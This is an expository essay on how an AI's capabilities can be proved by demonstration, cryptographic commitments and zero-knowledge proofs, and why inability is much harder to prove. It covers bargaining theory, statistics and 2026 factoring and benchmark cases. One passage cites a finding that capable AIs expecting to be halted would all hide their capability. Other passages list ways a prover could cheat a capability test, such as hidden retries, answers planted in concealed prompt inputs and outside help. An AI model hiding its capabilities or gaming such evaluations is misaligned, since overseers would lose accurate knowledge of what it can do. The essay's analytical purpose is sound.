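# Proving that an AI can do something and proving that it cannot: evidence, bargaining and bluffing

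## Bargaining when one side's strength is private

An AI agent can prove that it has an ability by using it once under fair conditions. Proving that it lacks the ability is much harder, because someone would have to rule out every input, tool and hidden copy with which it might still succeed. This difference matters in bargaining, because what an agent can get from a deal depends on what the other side believes that agent could do without one.

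A capability is the ability of a specified system, meaning a model with its tools and computing budget, to succeed at a specified task. The definition includes the tools and budget because the same model may fail at a task in a single reply but succeed with a day of computing time.

### Why rational parties fight at all

The usual account of bargaining under threat comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars recur even though they are costly. If both sides know that a fight will destroy something of value, they could agree beforehand on roughly the division they expect the fight to produce and keep what it would have destroyed.

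Fearon's illustration has two players dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. More generally, suppose A wins with probability p, and the two sides' costs of fighting, as shares of the prize, are c_A and c_B. If neither side minds risk, both prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists because fighting is costly, and it is wider if the players dislike risk.

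The two sides may fight because they disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. Fearon thought this disagreement itself needed explaining. Two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't. Both could gain by sharing what they know, because they would then see which deals are available, so we still need to explain why they don't.

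Fearon answers that each side also wants a good share. A side that would get more by looking stronger has a reason to exaggerate, and a side that fears exposing a weak point or spoiling a surprise attack has a reason to conceal. He defends two mechanisms that can lead to a fight. The first is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is the inability to make a binding promise, because a party that expects to grow stronger can't easily make a credible promise to keep today's terms. He grants that an indivisible prize could also cause a fight, but finds this less convincing, since the sides can usually divide its value through side payments or a lottery.

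The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is an example of the first mechanism. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service, and it knew far more than any European power except Britain about how its own reformed army would perform. Sharing that knowledge might have softened Russia's position. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

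Leaders in a crisis often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight, but Fearon himself knew of no clear case in which they took an opponent's firmness as a sign that the opponent was militarily stronger than they had thought. The limits of human reasoning may therefore explain more real disagreements about capability than secrets do. His theory is more reliable as an account of what people who reason carefully would face, which is how it has mostly been used for AI.

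### The same account applied to AI

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Jesse Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for avoiding conflict between powerful AI systems, drawing on international relations, game theory and other fields. A later essay by Clifton, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, builds directly on Fearon's list of causes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better.) Clifton gives several reasons to doubt that such systems would simply show each other what they know, for instance by letting a counterpart inspect copies of them. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build transparent successors, or may fall behind a rival while they try. Even for very advanced systems, the facts that determine how willing they are to fight may be so complex that only simulation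 that takes a lot of computation would reveal them, and a counterpart may be unable to check that what it has seen is genuine.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein emphasizes how hard it is to measure an AI's strength. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into a chance of winning a conflict, and there are no earlier conflicts between humans and AI to learn from. AI systems are also hard to interpret, and they can behave in surprising ways outside the conditions in which their developers tested them.

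But both sides might share most of this uncertainty, and shared uncertainty doesn't block a deal. If both sides' best guess is 50%, they can bargain on that basis. Goldstein acknowledges this objection and answers that humans and AIs may analyse the same data differently, that humans may be overconfident, and that a bluff is more effective when the listener has little to check it against. The last point fits Fearon's mechanism most closely. That mechanism requires an AI agent to know its own strength better than its opponent does, which is a narrower condition than AI being hard to measure.

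Two works from 2026 extend this approach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reverses Fearon's signalling games. A state about to gain a decisive advantage through AI tries to convince a rival that it would not use the advantage against the rival's sovereignty, so the private fact is what the state wants rather than what it can do. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how well off a peaceful bargain would leave humans, and stresses that bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if the talks failed. For humans facing a much stronger AI, that may be less than they had before AI existed. Mohseni also finds that, under certain conditions, highly capable AIs that expect humans to halt them will all hide their capability, whether or not they are aligned.

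### Cheap talk, costly signals and evidence

Game theorists call what an agent privately knows about itself its type. An agent's type can include its strength, costs and goals, but strength matters most for the asymmetry between proving an ability and proving an inability. An agent has roughly three ways to tell the other side its type, and each gives the other side a different reason to believe it.

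Cheap talk is a statement that any type could make without penalty. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning turned out to be sincere, but it made little impression in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Fearon proves a general version of this in a model where A makes a single demand and B either accepts it or fights. If B can first announce anything it likes, then in any equilibrium where A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the overall risk of war is the same as without the announcement. If some announcement led A to make a milder demand, every type of B would make it, and A would learn nothing from it.

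Talk can still carry information when different types want different things from the listener. In a negotiation over shares, they all want more.

A costly signal is an action that a weak type could take but would find too expensive or too risky. Mobilising troops is Fearon's standard case. It raises the danger of war, and a state that is ready to fight minds that danger less than a state that is bluffing. The signal works only if its cost falls harder on the type that the sender wants to distinguish itself from. However, the signal may bring on the war that better information should have prevented.

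Evidence works differently, because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. It is a message that only some types can send, so sending it rules out the others. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) uses the example of an agent who may or may not be able to play the piano. An agent who can play can either perform a classical sonata or bang randomly on the keys, while one who can't play can only bang. A sonata therefore proves that the agent can play, but banging proves nothing, since either type could have produced it. Lipman's *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) conclude that the agent cannot prove that she can't play. Similarly, in another of Lipman's examples, someone who holds $20 can prove that she has at least $10 by laying $10 on the table, but she can never prove that she has no more hidden.

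Evidence of this kind can prove that a side has at least a certain strength, but never that it has at most that strength. This is a serious restriction because the best-known result about evidence assumes that the types who want recognition can prove what they are. In that result, a side that stays silent reveals itself as the worst type, by reasoning economists call unraveling.

Ben-Porath and colleagues assume the asymmetry in the piano example by giving the non-player no message of her own. Whether an AI agent that lacks an ability is in the same position is a technical question, and the answer may differ from one ability to another.

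### Witnesses, sealed records and zero-knowledge proofs

The pianist example rests on an old point of logic. "There is an input on which this model writes a working exploit" is an existence claim, which is true if at least one such input exists. It can be proved with a witness, an example that anyone can check, which here is the input together with the exploit. "There is no such input" is a universal claim, a claim about every case in a range. One counterexample refutes it, but a thousand failed attempts to find one don't prove it, because the next attempt might succeed.

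Some universal claims can be proved. If the range is small, one can check every case, and mathematicians often prove statements about infinitely many numbers. Universal claims about a trained model are harder to prove because the range is enormous and there is seldom a theorem that covers it.

Two cryptographic tools help with parts of this problem. The first is a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record of some data, such as a model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed and that determine the model's behaviour). Game theorists use "commitment" differently, to mean a binding promise. To make the record, the owner adds a random string to the weights and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint and makes it infeasible to find two files with the same one. The owner then publishes the fingerprint, which by itself reveals nothing useful about the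 weights. If the owner later hands over the weights and the string, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check whether the file has changed. This establishes which model is under discussion, but gives no information about any other models the owner has.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims to see that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who was guessing would be right half the time, and would get twenty answers in a row right less than once in a million tries. After twenty correct answers, the man is convinced that his friend can tell the balls apart, but he still doesn't know which one is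 red.

Together, the two tools can in principle let the owner of a sealed model prove that that model reached a certain score on a test without showing anyone the weights. That could ease the Japanese problem of 1904, where showing strength meant giving away the plan. But the game with the balls can prove only that someone has an ability, not that they lack it. A friend with perfect sight could pass for colour-blind by answering at random, and no number of rounds would expose him.

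### Two agents and 100 units

Suppose agents A and B have to divide 100 units. A can offer B either 70 or 30 and keep the rest. If B refuses, they fight, and the winner takes all 100 units, but each side loses 10 units by fighting. B wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only B knows which it is.

For a strong B, conflict is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, so it refuses 30 and accepts 70. For a weak B, conflict is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so it accepts either offer. A gets 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from fighting a strong B.

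| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| A offers 30 | B accepts: A gets 70, B gets 30 | Conflict: A expects 20, B expects 60 |
| A offers 70 | B accepts: A gets 30, B gets 70 | B accepts: A gets 30, B gets 70 |

Let q be the probability A assigns to B being strong. Offering 70 brings A a certain 30. Offering 30 brings it 70 with probability 1 − q and 20 with probability q, for an expected payoff of 70 − 50q. This is more than 30 whenever q is below 0.8, so A makes the low offer even when it thinks B is probably strong. Compared with offering 70, the low offer loses A only 10 if B is strong and gains it 40 if B is weak.

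At q = 0.5, A offers 30, conflict follows half the time, and A's expected payoff is 45. If A had known B's type, it would have offered 70 to a strong B and 30 to a weak one, and its expected payoff would have been 50. A strong B would have received 70 instead of 60, and a weak B would have received 30 either way. At these odds, A's ignorance benefits neither side and reduces their combined payoff by 10 on average.

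In each case, some settlement is better for both sides than fighting, as Fearon's argument requires. Against a strong B it is any share for B between 60 and 80, and against a weak B any share between 20 and 40. These ranges don't overlap, so A has to know which B it is facing. Limiting A to two settlements simplifies the arithmetic, but it also affects the result. If A could name any figure, it would offer a B it knew to be strong barely more than 60, and B would gain almost nothing from being recognised.

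B can't solve this problem just by saying it is strong. If A offered 70 to anyone who claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the claim too and gain an extra 40. A costly signal would have to take at least 40 from a weak B, or the weak type would imitate it, and at most 10 from a strong B, which gains only 10 by getting 70 without a fight. Burning resources can't meet both conditions, because both types lose the same amount. A demonstration that only a strong B can give, with little loss to itself, would work.

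## What one successful demonstration proves

A demonstration by an AI agent needs a task, an answer and a way to test the answer. Suppose B claims that its model can factor large numbers, which means finding the prime numbers whose product they are. Call the model M, an input x, and the model's answer M(x). Let R(x, y) be a test that anyone can apply to an input x and a proposed answer y. For factoring, y passes if it is a whole number greater than 1 and smaller than x that divides x without remainder. B's claim is then:

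*There is an input x such that R(x, M(x)) holds.*

M stands for the whole system, including its tools and computing budget. One pair of input and answer proves this existence claim if the answer passes the test and M produced it, regardless of what happens on other inputs. Anyone can confirm that the answer passes. But a string of digits looks the same whether it came from a model, a person or an older program, so the pair alone proves only that x has this factor. A witness for the capability consists of the pair and some assurance that M produced the answer.

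### Why the answer must be easy to check

Factoring suits this purpose because finding a factor takes far more work than checking one, which takes a single division. The RSA numbers are a set of factoring challenges, each the product of two secret primes. Hall recalls in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that a team needed several months and thousands of computers to factor the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020.

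If checking an answer were as hard as finding it, A could never confirm that B had an ability that A lacked, which is the case that matters most in bargaining. As with factoring, the answers to some other tasks are easier to check than to find. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and A can test a software exploit on a spare copy of the program.

Many abilities that would matter in a conflict have no such test. Nobody can quickly check a plan for a long campaign, or a claim that an AI can win over a hostile public. A panel of experts could rate B's plan, but a high rating would show only that B can write plans that experts like.

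Even for factoring, the claim as written is too easy to satisfy. B could choose an input that reads "one factor of this number is 7; repeat it", and any model that can copy text would pass. B could also store the factors of one famous number in the model's weights. A useful claim is therefore about tasks that someone other than B draws from an agreed pool, with a fixed rule for turning each task into an input.

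### A demonstration step by step

Before anything runs, A and B agree on the pool of tasks, the test, the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts. B then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the surrounding software and any standing instructions. This stops B from switching models after seeing the task, as long as a later check confirms that the run used what B committed to. In the *NanoZK* (2026) protocol, for example, the verifier compares the committed weights with the identity of the announced model and rejects the run if they differ.

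Next, A chooses the task at random. For factoring, A can pick two large random primes, keep them secret and send B their product. B can't have prepared the answer, because A chose the number after B sealed the model. If A sent the number first, B could find the factors by some other method and write them into the weights before sealing the model. If A and B also want to convince a third party, who might suspect that A secretly gave B the primes, both should contribute to the random choice so that neither controls it.

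When the model runs, the main worry is outside help. Sealing the weights doesn't stop B from asking an expert or sending the task to a better model. A can insist that the model run on a computer that A has inspected and disconnected from the network, or B can supply a cryptographic proof that the sealed model produced the answer.

B could also hide failed attempts. Suppose its model solves such a task once in a hundred tries. If B secretly runs it 300 times, it has a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer, and A sees what looks like a success at the first try. Supervising the hardware prevents this. So does a proof of the run, if A supplies the random numbers the model uses to choose its words, because each input then has only one output that B can prove. A deadline doesn't prevent it, because B can run many copies at once.

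If answers are easy to test, though, B can solve the task by trying 300 times and keeping the answer that works. B then has the ability and has only understated how many tries it needs. Attempting 300 different tasks and presenting only the one it got right would be more misleading, but B can't do that when A chooses the task.

Finally, A applies the test to the answer.

Some cheating is still possible. Someone on A's side may leak the task. A human expert may be operating an approved tool, such as an online service. B may also have trained the sealed model for this one pool of tasks while letting A assume the model has a broader skill.

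Whether outside help counts as cheating depends on what A wants to know. If B could call the same expert during a conflict, the expert is part of B's strength, and A should bargain with that in mind. If A wants to know what copies of the model could do without B's staff, the expert's help makes the demonstration useless as evidence.

### Proving the run without showing the model

B may not want to hand over its weights, or even the answer. With a zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model), B can prove without revealing either that it has weights matching the published seal, and that a model with those weights, given the input x, returns some answer y that passes the test.

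Running a language model is a very long series of multiplications and additions, plus a few other functions. The prover's software writes the run as a system of equations linking the weights, the input and every intermediate value. It seals the values the prover wants to hide, then answers random challenges about the equations. If B has falsified a step, the challenges will almost certainly expose an equation that fails. *NanoZK* divides this work by layer, the repeated processing stage that makes up such models. The prover publishes a fingerprint of the model's state at each boundary between layers and proves each layer separately, so the work can proceed in parallel. Each layer's proof is only about 7 kilobytes.

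To hide the answer, B must include the test in the proof. This adds little computation if the test is a division. If the test involves running an exploit against a whole operating system, the proof must also cover the operating system, and the figures below, which cover only the model, would be a poor guide to the total.

Hidden inputs are a more serious problem. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI systems in use, defines these proofs as concealing the inputs too. If the inputs are hidden, B could solve the task elsewhere, put the answer in a hidden part of the prompt and have the model copy it out. The proof would still be valid, because the sealed model did produce that answer from that input. B could also supply the answer through text that a tool returns during the run. A should therefore insist on seeing the whole input, or require B to seal the hidden part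 before A draws the task.

### What such proofs cost

In late 2025, proving a model's computation looked prohibitively slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, for each token (a word or piece of a word) produced by a 7-billion-parameter model. It reports that zkLLM, a faster system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

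That estimate is probably far too high, because it assumes a separate full pass for every token. Once an answer is complete, a single pass over the text reproduces the model's prediction at every position. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token on a model of the same size. At that rate, 803 seconds is enough for about 2,000 tokens, so the proof took minutes rather than weeks.

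Measurements from 2026 vary widely, partly because the hardware does. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 48 seconds for the same system at the same model size with 2,048 tokens, excluding one-off setup. This was still 249 times as long as running the model. Even small models are slow on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the largest tested version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, needed almost nine minutes for 16 tokens.

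Newer systems are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that sealing a model and proving a 512-token run takes 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. *Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a model with 32 billion parameters, or about 15 to 25 seconds for 1,000 tokens. By this measure it is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor, and it doesn't yet hide the weights. *Sable* also reports that a rival system, FlashProve, does offer zero knowledge and takes 0.56 picoseconds per token for each parameter the model actually uses.

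At FlashProve's rate, one such machine would take about 16 hours to prove a million-token run of a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. This is a minimum, because FlashProve works on passages of 1,024 tokens, and the computation that relates tokens to one another grows faster than the length of the text.

*Beyond Training* judged in September 2026 that the technique still needed research, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered the technique. It objected that the overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Even the newer, lower overhead is a heavy burden for a company that would have to prove every reply to every customer. But a demonstration before an important deal happens once, so the parties could spend a day on it.

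Some checks need less computation but give up some of the protection. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* seals a run in about 6 milliseconds, but the prover must then reveal some of the weights and intermediate values. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a model with 70 billion parameters by sealing the run in 163 parts and proving only five, three chosen at random and two "anchors". Sealing and proving took 21 minutes for an input of at most eight tokens. If a cheat falsified a single part other than the anchors, the three random checks would catch it only about 2% of the time. Sampling may deter a provider that answers thousands of queries and would lose its reputation if caught, but it is much weaker protection when everything depends on one run.

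### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Even a perfect proof of one run doesn't establish how often the model would succeed. If B's success rate were below 5%, B would pass a single fresh trial less than 5% of the time. So after one success, A can rule out only rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. After n successes in n trials, the lowest rate A can't rule out is the nth root of 0.05.

| Successes in fresh trials | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
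|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | at least 5% |
| 9 of 10 | at least 61% |
| 10 of 10 | at least 74% |
| 59 of 59 | at least 95% |

Confidence here means that the method would give A a lower limit that is too high at most one time in twenty. This requires A to fix the number of trials in advance and draw each task independently from the same pool. Ten versions of one puzzle provide little more evidence than a single trial, and ten successes with 200-digit numbers give no lower limit for 300-digit numbers. Failed trials can similarly put an upper limit on the success rate, but only for the conditions tested.

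How much a low success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. If B can test its own answers and try again freely, a 5% success rate gives it a 95% chance of succeeding within 59 attempts. Someone searching offline for a way into a computer system may be in that position. If the first failed attempt alerts the target, B has only a 5% chance of success.

In the earlier game with 100 units, A makes the generous offer only if it is at least 80% sure that B is strong. Suppose a strong B passes a fresh trial 90% of the time and a weak B passes 30% of the time. After one success, A's probability that B is strong rises from 50% to 75%, and A still makes the low offer. A second success raises it to 90%, and A makes the generous offer of 70. If a weak B could never pass, one success would be enough. So A needs to know how often a weak B would pass, as well as how often a strong one would.

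### Two results from September 2026

On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with the company's model Claude. Weis (2026) printed the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*. A computer can multiply the factors instantly, and a reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

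The factors would multiply to the same number if Weis had worked without Claude, or if someone who had kept the original primes had sent them to him. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The calculation then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one GPU would do in 30 years. The system that factored the number was therefore Claude, a researcher, other people's software and a lot of hardware. Anyone with a key of that size has good reason to worry about the whole combination. But the factors don't show that Claude could do the same without the researcher and the GPUs, or that the researcher couldn't have managed without Claude.

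The method is even less clear for RSA-260, which was factored 16 days earlier. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor online and attributed it to "good old paper and pencil". Hall reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, but noted conflicting statements from Devin, Cognition's AI agent. On Root.cz, a technology site, kjfriedo credited GPUs and AI agents in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. These accounts can't all be right, but anyone can confirm the factor with one division.

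Credit is also disputed in a biology case. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of one family, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One report described an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

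Other scientists can look up the sequences and see the repeats. Anthropic's laboratory also found that the repeats produce separate RNA molecules during an infection, which suggests that they have a function, but nobody yet knows what it is. No experiment has shown the system editing a gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work contains "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking them, and thinks it more likely that the company understated how much the search relied on earlier knowledge and human guidance. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them, according to the New York Times story that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really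 make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Anthropic offers evidence about how the agents worked. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA directly and recognises the unusual repeats. The transcripts are good evidence that Claude noticed the pattern during the search, but weaker evidence about what the model had learned beforehand or how much the scientists' expertise shaped the instructions. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who says such systems do well at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field" and points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

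If Mestre had published a cryptographic fingerprint of his dissertation draft before September, he could now reveal the draft and prove that he had the finding first, though not that Claude had learned it from him. To test whether Claude can make such discoveries, Anthropic could seal the model and let outside biologists choose DNA data collected after its training. A success would be much stronger evidence of the ability, but it wouldn't show who should get the credit for this enzyme system.

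## What a claim of inability has to cover

In the factoring example, B's model M has the ability if there is an input x for which R(x, M(x)) holds. The opposite claim is:

*For every input x, R(x, M(x)) fails.*

This formula covers only one fixed system, M, but before a conflict B could add tools, raise the computing budget or train the model further. We call each complete way of running the model a setup, and write θ(s) for the success rate under setup s on tasks from the agreed pool. B can do the task at rate r if at least one setup within its reach has θ(s) ≥ r, and can't if every such setup has θ(s) < r. A therefore needs to know the highest θ(s) among the setups within B's reach, but a test under one setup gives only a lower limit on it.

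The rate r has to be part of the claim. A language model usually picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities, and almost every token has at least a tiny chance. Even a model with no ability to factor could print the right 135-digit factor by luck, perhaps once in 10^135 tries. The claim "it never succeeds" is therefore false of nearly every model, but only because of lucky successes too rare to matter.

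### What "every" ranges over

The prompt is the largest part of the range. A fixes the task, but B chooses the words around it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens (about a paragraph of English). A machine that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 of them. Most of the 10^500 are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^100 prompts would remain.

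These numbers somewhat overstate the difficulty, since similar prompts tend to produce similar results. A model that fails on a thousand different phrasings of a question will probably fail on the next one. But this statistical inference only covers prompts like those A has tried, and B may have found an unusual one.

A claim of inability also has to cover repeated runs, because random sampling can make the same prompt fail on one run and succeed on the next. If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 100 runs will all fail.

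Tools and computing budgets also vary. A test of Claude alone, with a few minutes to answer, would have shown very little about whether it could help a researcher with 30 GPU-years of computing to factor RSA-896.

Further training is the hardest part of the range to bound. A little training on worked examples may bring out a skill that prompts don't. But with no limit on training, B could replace M's weights with those of any other model of the same design, and the claim would no longer be about M. A claim of inability therefore has to include a limit on training, such as a maximum number of examples and hours of computing.

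If the claim is about B rather than M, it also covers every other model B owns, has hidden or could rent.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists the 100% score, dated 17 November 2026.

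The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about an earlier model, explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

At the highest reasoning effort, that earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% for about $26,000 on the standard setup and 98.6% for about $17,000 on the adapted one. Its score on the standard setup did not rise steadily with effort. It was 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low effort and 38.6% at medium effort. A tester who stopped at low effort might have concluded that reasoning made the model worse at these games.

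OpenAI had noticed the memory problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on the benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the trouble to the test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part of it. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text the model wrote to about a sixth.

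OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a setup that suited its own model. But ARC Prize now reports results from both setups because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapted one tests a model with the memory features its developer built for it.

This choice can affect which of two models scores higher. Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 81.2% on the standard setup, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but in ARC Prize's table, Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and GPT-6.2 has 100%.

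So 70.3% was a sound measurement of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but would have been a bad estimate of the most the model could do. In a conflict, B would use whichever setup worked best, so A should want to know the higher figure. The better setup here used features already in the developer's own products, but a tester can't count on the best setup being so easy to find.

### Short proofs that something exists, and that it doesn't

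Instead of testing, B could try to prove mathematically that no input works. The results from complexity theory, which studies how much work a computer needs to answer a question, are partly discouraging.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It belongs to co-NP if every "no" has such a proof. "Does this number have a factor other than 1 and itself?" is in NP, because any such factor is a proof.

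That question is also in co-NP. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime number has a short proof that it is prime. For a 135-digit prime, that proof rules out about 10^67 possible divisors without trying them one by one. So a universal claim can have a short proof even when its range is enormous, if the problem has enough of the right kind of structure, which a trained neural network may lack.

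Researchers have studied this question for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output that meets a given condition. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete when the limits and the condition are linear inequalities. This means that the problem is in NP and that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer of ReLU units.

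The problem is hard because a small network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0), and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". This condition fails only when a and b are false and c is true. A unit that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in every other.

The network's inputs could also lie between 0 and 1, so each variable x needs a penalty of ½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x), which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. The network adds up all these terms. None is negative, so the network can output 0 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

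B can prove that the network can output 0 by showing an input that produces it, but to prove that it can't, B has to prove that the puzzle has no solution, which makes the claim of inability co-NP-complete. If NP and co-NP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, no method can provide a short, quickly checkable proof for every true claim of this kind.

This is a result about the worst case. If that widely held belief is correct, there is no general method that B could always rely on, though some networks do have a short proof.

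Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, raise a further difficulty because theorists usually let their inputs be any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a transformer accepts at least one input, for the idealised transformers that theorists often study. If the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do on a real computer, an algorithm exists, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard. The problem is therefore outside NP, so some "yes" answers have no short proof that can be checked quickly. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin found that verifying a simplified kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer's description.

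These stronger results affect proofs of ability too. Some of the transformers they cover accept an input but have no short witness for it. But a real model has a maximum prompt length. If a working prompt fits within it, B can show the prompt to A, who can run the model to check, provided A and B also fix the random numbers and limit the length of the answer. The question is then in NP again, and ability is again easier to prove than inability.

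### Ten failures are as informative as ten successes

With a fixed setup and pool of tasks, the asymmetry between proving ability and proving inability disappears. Ten successes in ten independent trials support a success rate of at least 74% at 95% confidence, and ten failures in ten support a rate of at most 26%.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To put the rate below 1%, A needs enough trials that a model with a 1% rate would fail them all at most 5% of the time:

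0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So A needs 299 failures in a row. For small rates the upper limit is roughly 3/n, since ln 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Proving a success rate above 99% would take 299 successes in a row, so proving reliability is no easier for B than proving inability. But B rarely needs to prove that much, because even a low success rate is a threat when B can retry freely. For the same reason, A may need to know that the rate is extremely low before it can dismiss the threat.

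How low B's success rate must be depends on how many attempts B could make. If B can try 1,000 times in secret and A wants B's overall chance of success to be no more than 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.005%. To establish this at 95% confidence, A needs about 58,400 failures in a row, or about 58 tests for every attempt B could make. This soon becomes impractical if an attempt takes B little effort and a test takes A a lot.

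One success refutes the claim that the model never does something, but not the claim that it does so less than 1% of the time. A can still support the second claim after one success if it planned for 473 trials instead of 299.

In their 2026 conference paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test. The tester chooses a threshold success rate, runs a fixed number of trials and checks whether there are few enough successes to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. They also describe a version where the tester checks the evidence during the trials and stops once it is strong enough in either direction. If the model really lacks the ability, this version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

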